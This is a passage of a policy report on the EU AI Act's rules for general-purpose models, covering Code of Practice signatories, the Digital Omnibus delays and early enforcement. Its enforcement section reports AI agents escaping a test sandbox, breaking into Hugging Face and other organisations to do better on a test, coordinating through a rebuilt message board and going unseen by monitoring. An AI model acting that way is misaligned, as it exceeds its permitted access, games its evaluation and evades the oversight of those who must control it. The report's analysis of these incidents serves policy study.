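Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 on 9 September. The September list omitted eight of the earlier signatories, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and added AI Studio Delta. None of the eight is a frontier developer, and the list includes no explanation for the changes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were on both lists.

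xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

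Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He warned that it would hold back AI in Europe and hurt European companies.

Kaplan has a point that the Code goes further than the law, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, board committees or protection for whistleblowers. But the Code is only one way to comply, and a company that thinks a measure goes too far can decline to sign and defend a different method, as Meta has chosen to do. His complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because Article 55 is much vaguer than the Code, and a company that doesn't sign has to wait for the Commission to judge methods that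 no regulator has approved in advance. However, the Commission was still explaining parts of the Code fifteen months after publishing it, which supports his complaint.

Meta also resisted oversight in the United States. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the last major American developer still refusing to submit its models for federal review that June. Meta did sign the Washington accord in September, and it also signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

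Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories, but they signed the labelling code, which is easy to confuse with the one discussed here.

No Chinese developer appears on the September list for the general-purpose Code, and Chinese model developers stayed out of the labelling code too. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying describes a dilemma for these companies. Signing might help them sell in Europe but provoke Beijing into restricting the export of their most advanced weights, while staying out means higher compliance costs and less influence over the rules. Zhang was writing about labelling, but the dilemma would be at least as difficult for a code that requires companies to describe their models' dangerous abilities to a foreign regulator.

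Zhang also warns, correctly, that open release will not exempt Chinese developers from the systemic-risk duties. However, she applies those duties to frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more, and the Act has no such cutoff. The question matters more as European businesses adopt Chinese open models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Zhang attributes the trend partly to price and partly to June 2026, when American export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline worldwide and European customers saw how quickly they could lose access.

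### Did most frontier developers sign?

The answer depends on which companies count as frontier developers. The Act does not list them, so the groups below are a judgement. The Chinese companies are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models Zhang names as the ones European and American businesses are adopting.

| Group | Companies | Signed in full | Signed at least the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
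| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| The same five, plus Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| The same five, plus the four Chinese companies | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| All twelve | 12 | 6 | 7 |

Most Western frontier developers signed, by any of these counts, but fewer than half of the nine leading American and Chinese companies did. Of all twelve companies, seven signed the safety chapter and no more than half signed the whole Code.

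A headcount also gives every company equal weight. In July 2025, the chapter's drafters named one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the most advanced models, and all three companies signed the full Code. The Code therefore covers the developers whose models most concerned its drafters, and its main gaps are Meta and China. It is more accurate to say that most Western frontier developers accepted the safety chapter and no Chinese developer did.

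### Why American companies signed while Washington objected

The companies decided whether to sign the Code in July 2025, the same month Trump's advisers asked agencies to remove rules that hindered AI. One explanation for signing is market access. A company that wants to sell to Europeans must obey Articles 53 and 55 regardless of US policy, and following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI described signing as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

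But companies do not have to sign the Code to sell in the EU. Meta did not sign it and stayed in the market. Market access is therefore a better explanation for American companies' compliance with the Act than for the decision by some of them to sign the Code.

The other explanation is that developers were already doing much of what the safety chapter calls for. Several had published their own policies on dangerous capabilities before the Code existed. In August 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for a hypothetical company. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on features common to developers' existing policies, and the two fit into one document. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI later set out how its safety work already aligned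 with the Code. That is weaker evidence, since a company about to face enforcement has a strong incentive to claim alignment.

The resemblance is partly deliberate. Developers commented on the drafts, and the chapter defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to manage risk. If they all became less careful, best practice would decline too. The chapter partly guards against this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

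xAI's choice favours the overlap explanation. It had the same commercial reason as its rivals to sign all three chapters, but accepted the one on safety and rejected the ones it considered costly. Meta's refusal is harder to explain this way, because Meta too had published a policy on frontier risks. It had also released the weights of its leading models, and a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. That would make parts of the chapter awkward for Meta, though Mistral publishes weights as well and signed.

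Some companies may also have signed the Code to gain influence. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. The AI Office now chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code.

Some companies signed the Code of Practice despite reservations about the Act. Google signed while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Mistral, which also signed, had been among the companies asking for a two-year delay.

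Companies probably signed more because the safety chapter overlapped with their existing policies than because they wanted access to the European market, though market access probably better explains why they comply at all. If so, the chapter changed their behaviour less in 2025 than its length suggests. It matters more if the political mood changes and a developer wants to drop its voluntary safety policy, because the developer would still have to satisfy Article 55 to sell in Europe. Signing also carried little immediate risk in 2025, since enforcement was a year away. The large American signatories were still on the list in September 2026, five weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine them.

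## Whether the EU kept its rules under pressure

The EU kept its duties on general-purpose models and their original dates, but it loosened other AI rules. It dropped a draft law on liability for harm from AI and postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The duties will require developers to manage these systems' risks, so the delay loosened a safety rule, though not one aimed at frontier developers.

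### Pressure from European companies and governments

The main argument for loosening the rules came from Draghi's 2024 report. He argued that heavy, overlapping rules stop innovative European companies from growing, and he urged the EU to cut regulation, particularly for technology companies, as Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports. EU leaders then asked the Commission to simplify existing law. Since February 2025, the Commission has proposed ten "omnibus" packages on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The AI package was part of this much wider campaign, most of which had nothing to do with American technology companies.

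The Commission gave up the AI Liability Directive early in that campaign. It had proposed the directive in 2022 so that courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It announced the withdrawal in its annual work programme, saying that it foresaw no agreement on the draft. The programme came out on the same day as Vance's speech, so officials must have written it before they heard him. The draft had never become law, so withdrawing it removed no existing duty. But the withdrawal ended an attempt to add one, and the prospect of paying damages can make companies careful even where no regulator is monitoring them.

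On 3 July 2025, a month before the general-purpose duties took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. They wanted it to cover both the general-purpose and the high-risk duties (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter, now lists 58 signatories. A few, such as Mistral, train general-purpose models. Many more, such as Airbus, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas and Carrefour, are large businesses that mainly want to use AI and had more to fear from the high-risk rules. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative.

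The signatories did not ask the EU to repeal the Act. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons quoted by Out-Law News, called the letter remarkable because the signatories accepted the need for AI regulation and complained about legal uncertainty. Their complaint was reasonable, since the Code of Practice was two months late and the standards for high-risk systems did not exist yet.

Some governments wanted a delay too. Earlier that summer Poland had circulated a paper suggesting "stop the clock" laws to postpone digital rules, as the EU had already done with duties on companies' environmental and social conduct. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI, and most member states supported changes to the timetable, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an essay by the policy scholar Philip Haynes.

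The Commission was more open to a pause than Regnier's refusal on 4 July suggests. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports that in June the Commission had said it was open to one if compliance tools were not ready. Virkkunen linked any delay for high-risk systems to progress on standards. Kroet reports that officials were also considering giving companies until the end of 2025 to implement the Code. On 9 July, 52 academics, other experts and organisations wrote to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act, as EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) describes. The Commission published the Code the next day, which removed the companies' best argument for postponing the duties on general-purpose AI.

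### What Washington objected to

The Trump administration aimed most of its threats at laws other than those on AI, as Vance had in Paris. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets rules, but did not mention AI laws. His later threat over Google's fine concerned the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how dominant platforms treat competitors and customers.

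American officials also objected to the AI Act, though less publicly. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, the clearest case of US pressure on the frontier rules themselves. The Commission published the Code three months later anyway. In November a senior EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital rules, in a story The Irish Times carried as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) adds that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had been urging a pause for months.

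On 7 November, when asked about American pressure, Regnier said that the EU listens to concerns but that a third country does not decide its laws. Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) reports that he said the concerns came from industry and member states. Neither account settles whether American pressure influenced the EU. The official who spoke of "engaging" was anonymous and did not say what Washington had asked for or received. Regnier, as a Commission spokesman, would be unlikely to admit taking instructions from a foreign government.

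Trump's tariff threats over the EU's platform rules may also have helped to loosen the AI Act, even though they weren't about that law. The Irish Times reports that EU officials fear he might start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. Officials with those fears have a reason to make whatever concessions are easiest, and a delay would have been an easy one because European companies were already requesting it.

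### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once it decided that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines at the end of 2027 and in August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the flexible start and made the final deadlines fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner.

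The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and Parliament followed on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April but disagreed about products that already have their own EU safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They reached a deal on 7 May. On 16 June Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June.

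CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had warned that the high-risk duties would legally apply if negotiations on the Omnibus ran past August. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the first of those duties would have started.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
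| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
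| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### What legislators simplified and added

The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, weakens or narrows several duties as well as delaying them. Companies that supply or use AI must now take measures to help their staff understand it, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. An AI component that only assists users or improves a product's performance doesn't make the product high-risk, unless the component's failure would endanger health or safety. Relief that the Act already gave small businesses, such as simpler paperwork, now extends to somewhat larger ones.

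The EU relaxed the AI Act most for machinery. Machinery manufacturers will follow the EU's machinery law instead of most of the Act, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For other products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can lift AI Act duties that those laws duplicate, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

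Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose. It also breaks the rule if it has not built in reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

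The new rule on software that undresses people imposes a binding duty to prevent serious harm, so it counts as a safety rule, although it has little to do with catastrophic risk. It also shows that legislators were willing to add a restriction on American companies to a deregulation package, though this case was unusually easy because few politicians want to defend such software.

### Whether the delay was cosmetic

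Critics attacked the Omnibus from both sides. Raposo called its changes cosmetic and is largely right about the text. A company that makes hiring software will still have to meet the main requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, but 16 months later than first planned.

For some products, the delay will last longer than 16 months. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version to private employers for years without meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Software companies update their products often, so many will lose the exemption,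 but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid changes that count as significant.

Amnesty International and 39 other organisations made the opposite complaint before the final negotiations. Their *Open Letter* argued that the Omnibus left people without adequate protection from systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools, and objected that the Commission had skipped an impact assessment and a proper public consultation. The procedural complaint is serious because the Commission was reopening a law that had not fully taken effect, with little evidence of how it worked in practice.

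The adopted text answers only part of their substantive criticism:

- The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but removed some details, including the company's reasons for claiming the exemption.
- The organisations feared weaker rules for medical AI. Medical devices stayed under the AI Act, but how much protection patients keep depends on which duties the Commission decides are duplicates.
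- Bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request a company's AI Act documents through the market regulator. The organisations had warned that this would weaken those bodies' independence, and legislators went ahead.

The changes are more than cosmetic, but they don't gut the rules. Someone treated unfairly by a hiring or credit system in 2027 will have less protection than the EU promised in 2024. However, none of the complaints in the letter concerned the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

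### What changed for general-purpose models

Legislators did not amend Article 53 or Article 55, so every duty on general-purpose models survived. They also deliberately kept the start dates for those duties. In Article 113, which lists the Act's start dates, they rewrote the entry before the general-purpose duties to add the new ban and the entry after them to postpone the high-risk duties, but left the general-purpose entry unchanged.

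Legislators made one change to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Legislators said formal approval was unnecessary because a code has limited legal effect. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate, so the change doesn't reduce what a frontier developer has to do.

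The EU strengthened oversight of products built on general-purpose models, at least on paper. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and order companies to give it access to their systems. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Legislators wrote that the Office should have adequate resources but made this subject to the normal budget process, so the number of staff is still to be decided.

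The Commission could still weaken the general-purpose rules without another Omnibus, because it kept its power to change the compute threshold. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A higher threshold might be sensible, as the Code's drafters argued, but raising it would also be a quick way to release developers from the safety duties.

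### Why the model rules kept their date

In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the Omnibus, legislators say they delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. These problems affected general-purpose models less, because their developers had the Code and their regulator, the AI Office, already existed.

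Virkkunen had linked a delay to standards in July 2025, so the standards explanation is more than an excuse made up that November. Draghi drew a similar distinction in a September speech, saying that the first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities, but that the high-risk stage should be paused. If the Code had still been unfinished that autumn, the case for delaying the general-purpose duties would have been almost as strong as the case for delaying the high-risk rules.

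Legislators may also have left the general-purpose duties in place partly because they already applied. Suspending them would have rewarded companies that had done nothing to prepare and annoyed those that had signed the Code. But this can't fully explain the outcome, because legislators weakened the duty to train staff in AI, which had applied since February 2025. They could also have postponed fines for model providers without suspending any duty, since the Commission's power to impose them was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, the same day as the first high-risk duties. An early draft of the Omnibus did propose postponing fines under the separate transparency rules until August 2027, according to The Irish Times.

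The small number of companies with systemic-risk duties probably mattered too. Most of them are rich and foreign, whereas the high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers across Europe, including many small businesses that elected politicians hear from regularly. This is an inference from who has to comply, since legislators did not give it as a reason. It is consistent with the Omnibus, which gives special treatment to machinery and smaller companies but no comparable relief to frontier developers.

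The best of the three explanations is that the Code was available, and the small number of companies covered helps explain why nobody fought harder for a delay. Both reasons make the general-purpose rules look fairly secure for now. They also suggest that legislators kept the rules partly because they put little burden on European businesses, which might change if more European companies trained models large enough to fall under the safety duties.

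### How much of the retreat came from Washington

European companies and governments were probably responsible for most of the retreat. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, attributes the proposal to concerns from industry and member states about the pace of the rules and the missing standards. The negotiators' last big dispute also points to European influence, because it was about products with their own safety laws, an issue that matters much more to Merz and German manufacturers than to OpenAI or Google. If Washington had directed the changes, the obvious target would have been the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies.

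American companies also benefit from the delay, because they sell hiring software and other high-risk systems in Europe. Those with generative AI products already on sale got four extra months to mark their output. Legislators cut this from the six months the Commission had proposed, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A large company may also prefer dealing with one AI Office to dealing with 27 national regulators, even if the Office can search its premises.

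American influence is hardest to judge where the US government and European industry wanted the same thing. Fear of tariffs may have made officials in Brussels more willing to accept a delay to the high-risk rules, or led them to propose it sooner. But the Polish paper, the companies' letter and the missing standards would probably have led to some delay under any American president. The evidence does not show precisely how much of the delay was due to American pressure. On general-purpose models, where American and European demands also overlapped, neither the US mission nor the companies that wanted a two-year pause got what they wanted.

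## How the EU has enforced its model rules since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had left unchanged in the Omnibus. By 6 December it had sent developers at least two rounds of formal questions but had announced no model evaluations, corrective orders or fines. Its hardest case is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

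### The powers and their order

Four articles of the AI Act give the Commission its powers over model developers, and it uses these powers through the AI Office. The table lists them from mildest to harshest, in the same order as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The figure for the maximum fine comes from WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
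|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | More than 30 providers in August, then OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit is the higher one. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. This applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

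Companies must answer requests under Article 91. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing, so it doesn't first have to show that the company's model is dangerous. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another before fining it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

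Before evaluating a model under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the AI Board. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access the Commission can demand. Officials can ask for access to everything the company's employees can reach, including the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that runs the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they are using it. The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging of what the officials do. With those logs, a developer could learn how the Office tests models and prepare its next one accordingly.

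The Commission can hire independent experts to do this work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous twelve months.

Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can also ask to see the evidence. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but can reopen it if the company gave misleading information or broke commitments that the Commission had made binding.

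The Commission does not have to use the four powers in sequence. It can request information, evaluate a model or demand changes without opening proceedings for a fine. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening such proceedings if the company appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A missing procedural step therefore does not explain why the Commission had not evaluated any models by December.

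Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but few of the most capable models now in use are that old, because frontier developers replace their models often.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in an interview published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, and has probably seen the requests. A news report from the G20 meeting in North Carolina dated the requests to 1 September, which must be wrong. The requests came about a week before Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, so they were not a response to the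 principles, though Washington's general position was already well known.

Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Most of the questions were probably not about safety, so the number of companies questioned is weak evidence of how strictly the Commission enforces the duties on dangerous capabilities.

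The safety questions went to a smaller group. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them, but did not name the companies. The Commission had left some developers out, she said, because it had been in close contact with them for months. The questions covered:

- how developers prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
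- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

These subjects closely match the Code's safety chapter. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

With these requests, the AI Office also changed its method. During the grace period it had mostly relied on technical talks with companies. It planned to continue these after August and to use its formal powers where voluntary compliance failed, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Mätzler describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and says the first letters, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than their title suggested. The Office now expected developers to have worked out which rules cover their models,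 written their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

The Office has opened a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers to learn what companies may leave out when it asks them about themselves. Businesses that build products on another developer's model have a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), where they can complain if they think the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55.

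### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to do better on the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

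Two OpenAI employees gave more detail in a talk at a security conference in August. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, summarises the talk. Many copies of the models took part. They turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where one copy could post a working exploit for the others to use. After finding the board, OpenAI reset it and closed the gaps that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring system caught none of this. The company noticed only because unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage.

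Accounts differ on how Brussels found out about the breach. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article and a weak source, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Better sources, including Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, confirm that OpenAI notified the AI Office. Benifei was therefore wrong if he meant that OpenAI never told the Office, but the claim that it did so before going public rests mainly on the official's word. On either account, the Office depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened.

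OpenAI did not report every incident. In September independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt at exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

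These omissions may not have broken the law. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but does not clearly define how serious they must be, and the spokesperson confirmed only that there was no report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. A narrow reading lets the company decide which of its failures to report, and in the RubyGems case outsiders had to reveal the episode. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously.

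### Why testing before release is hard to reach

Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside the Act's duty to report serious incidents. That duty, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models already on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model Küsters discusses was unreleased.

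*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes instead that the Act covers this breach, but warns that it may not cover future ones. One fact in favour of coverage is that a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the small-business association DIGITAL SME points out. OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents involving it. The exemption for testing before release does not clearly apply when a released model breaks into someone else's computers.

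The case for coverage is therefore stronger than Küsters allows, but it depends on OpenAI having happened to include a released model in the test. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the damage to Hugging Face could have been just as bad, and the duty to report could have been much harder to establish. A rule with that result gives the least protection before release, when the danger may be greatest because developers are trying out their newest models and running their most demanding tests.

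A second route would treat the breach as evidence of poor risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, but lawyers questioned in October whether the Act covers both companies' incidents, because they happened during testing.

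The breach also happened during the grace period, so OpenAI might object to a fine for anything it did before 2 August. It would have less reason to object to questions about how it has changed its practices since then.

The exemption also limits what the Commission can do before a model is released. Stan writes that it can now evaluate models at that stage, but that is doubtful if the Act does not apply until a developer puts the model on the market. Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Guidance would be quickest, but it could not override an exemption in the Act. If the EU's Court of Justice read Article 2(8) broadly, only legislators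 could close the gap.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn the Commission formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Anthropic's incident was broadly similar to OpenAI's. A Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The Commission had said it would reserve its formal powers for this situation.

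Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the two incidents to the methods developers rely on to keep their models under control.

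By early December the companies had replied. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach. It would still have to send preliminary findings and wait for a reply, so any fine is unlikely before 2027.

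### Whether the Commission is moving too slowly

In the open letter of November 2026, The Future Society and its co-signatories urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its requests for information with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the risk had changed that year because the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European computers. Benifei had also called on the AI Office that summer to use its powers more actively.

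Virkkunen answers that enforcement is under way. At a summit in Dublin in October, she said that AI must remain under human control and that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Commission officials describe the requests as a first step, to be followed by formal measures if companies do not cooperate.

The Commission's pace is defensible. It sent its first requests three weeks after gaining its powers, and four months is a short time to investigate a large company, especially on a disputed point of law. Its record on evaluations is harder to defend, because they do not require settling whether the July breach was reportable. GPT-5.6 Sol is on the European market, and the Commission could order access to it under Article 92 without accusing OpenAI of anything.

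A staff shortage may be part of the reason. Stan put the AI Office's safety unit at 36 people in July, and Satariano and Kang put it at about 40 in September. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, and the same staff also have to read safety reports, follow incidents and prepare evaluations.

The think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the September figure. Pour Demain also co-wrote the November letter, so it has taken a side in this debate. Outside experts could make up part of the shortfall, since the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel without a public call. But officials would still have to decide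 what to test and whether the results justify an order.

National governments are less of an obstacle. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for supervising AI systems, but the missing contact points mainly affect the high-risk rules, which have been delayed.

The Commission's record so far does little to show whether the independence view or the dilution view is right. Its formal questions to American companies show that it is willing to use its powers despite Washington's opposition, but they place little burden on those companies and are unlikely to provoke tariffs.

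## South Korea's AI Basic Act: safety duties with deferred penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Like the EU, it places safety duties on developers of the largest AI systems. It also sets rules for sensitive uses of AI and for labeling AI-generated content. But the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has put off most investigations and fines until at least January 2027. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government also believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the duties on the largest systems.

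The EU's duties on models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, so South Korea's were not the first of their kind in the world, although officials presented them that way.

### How the Act passed and kept its start date

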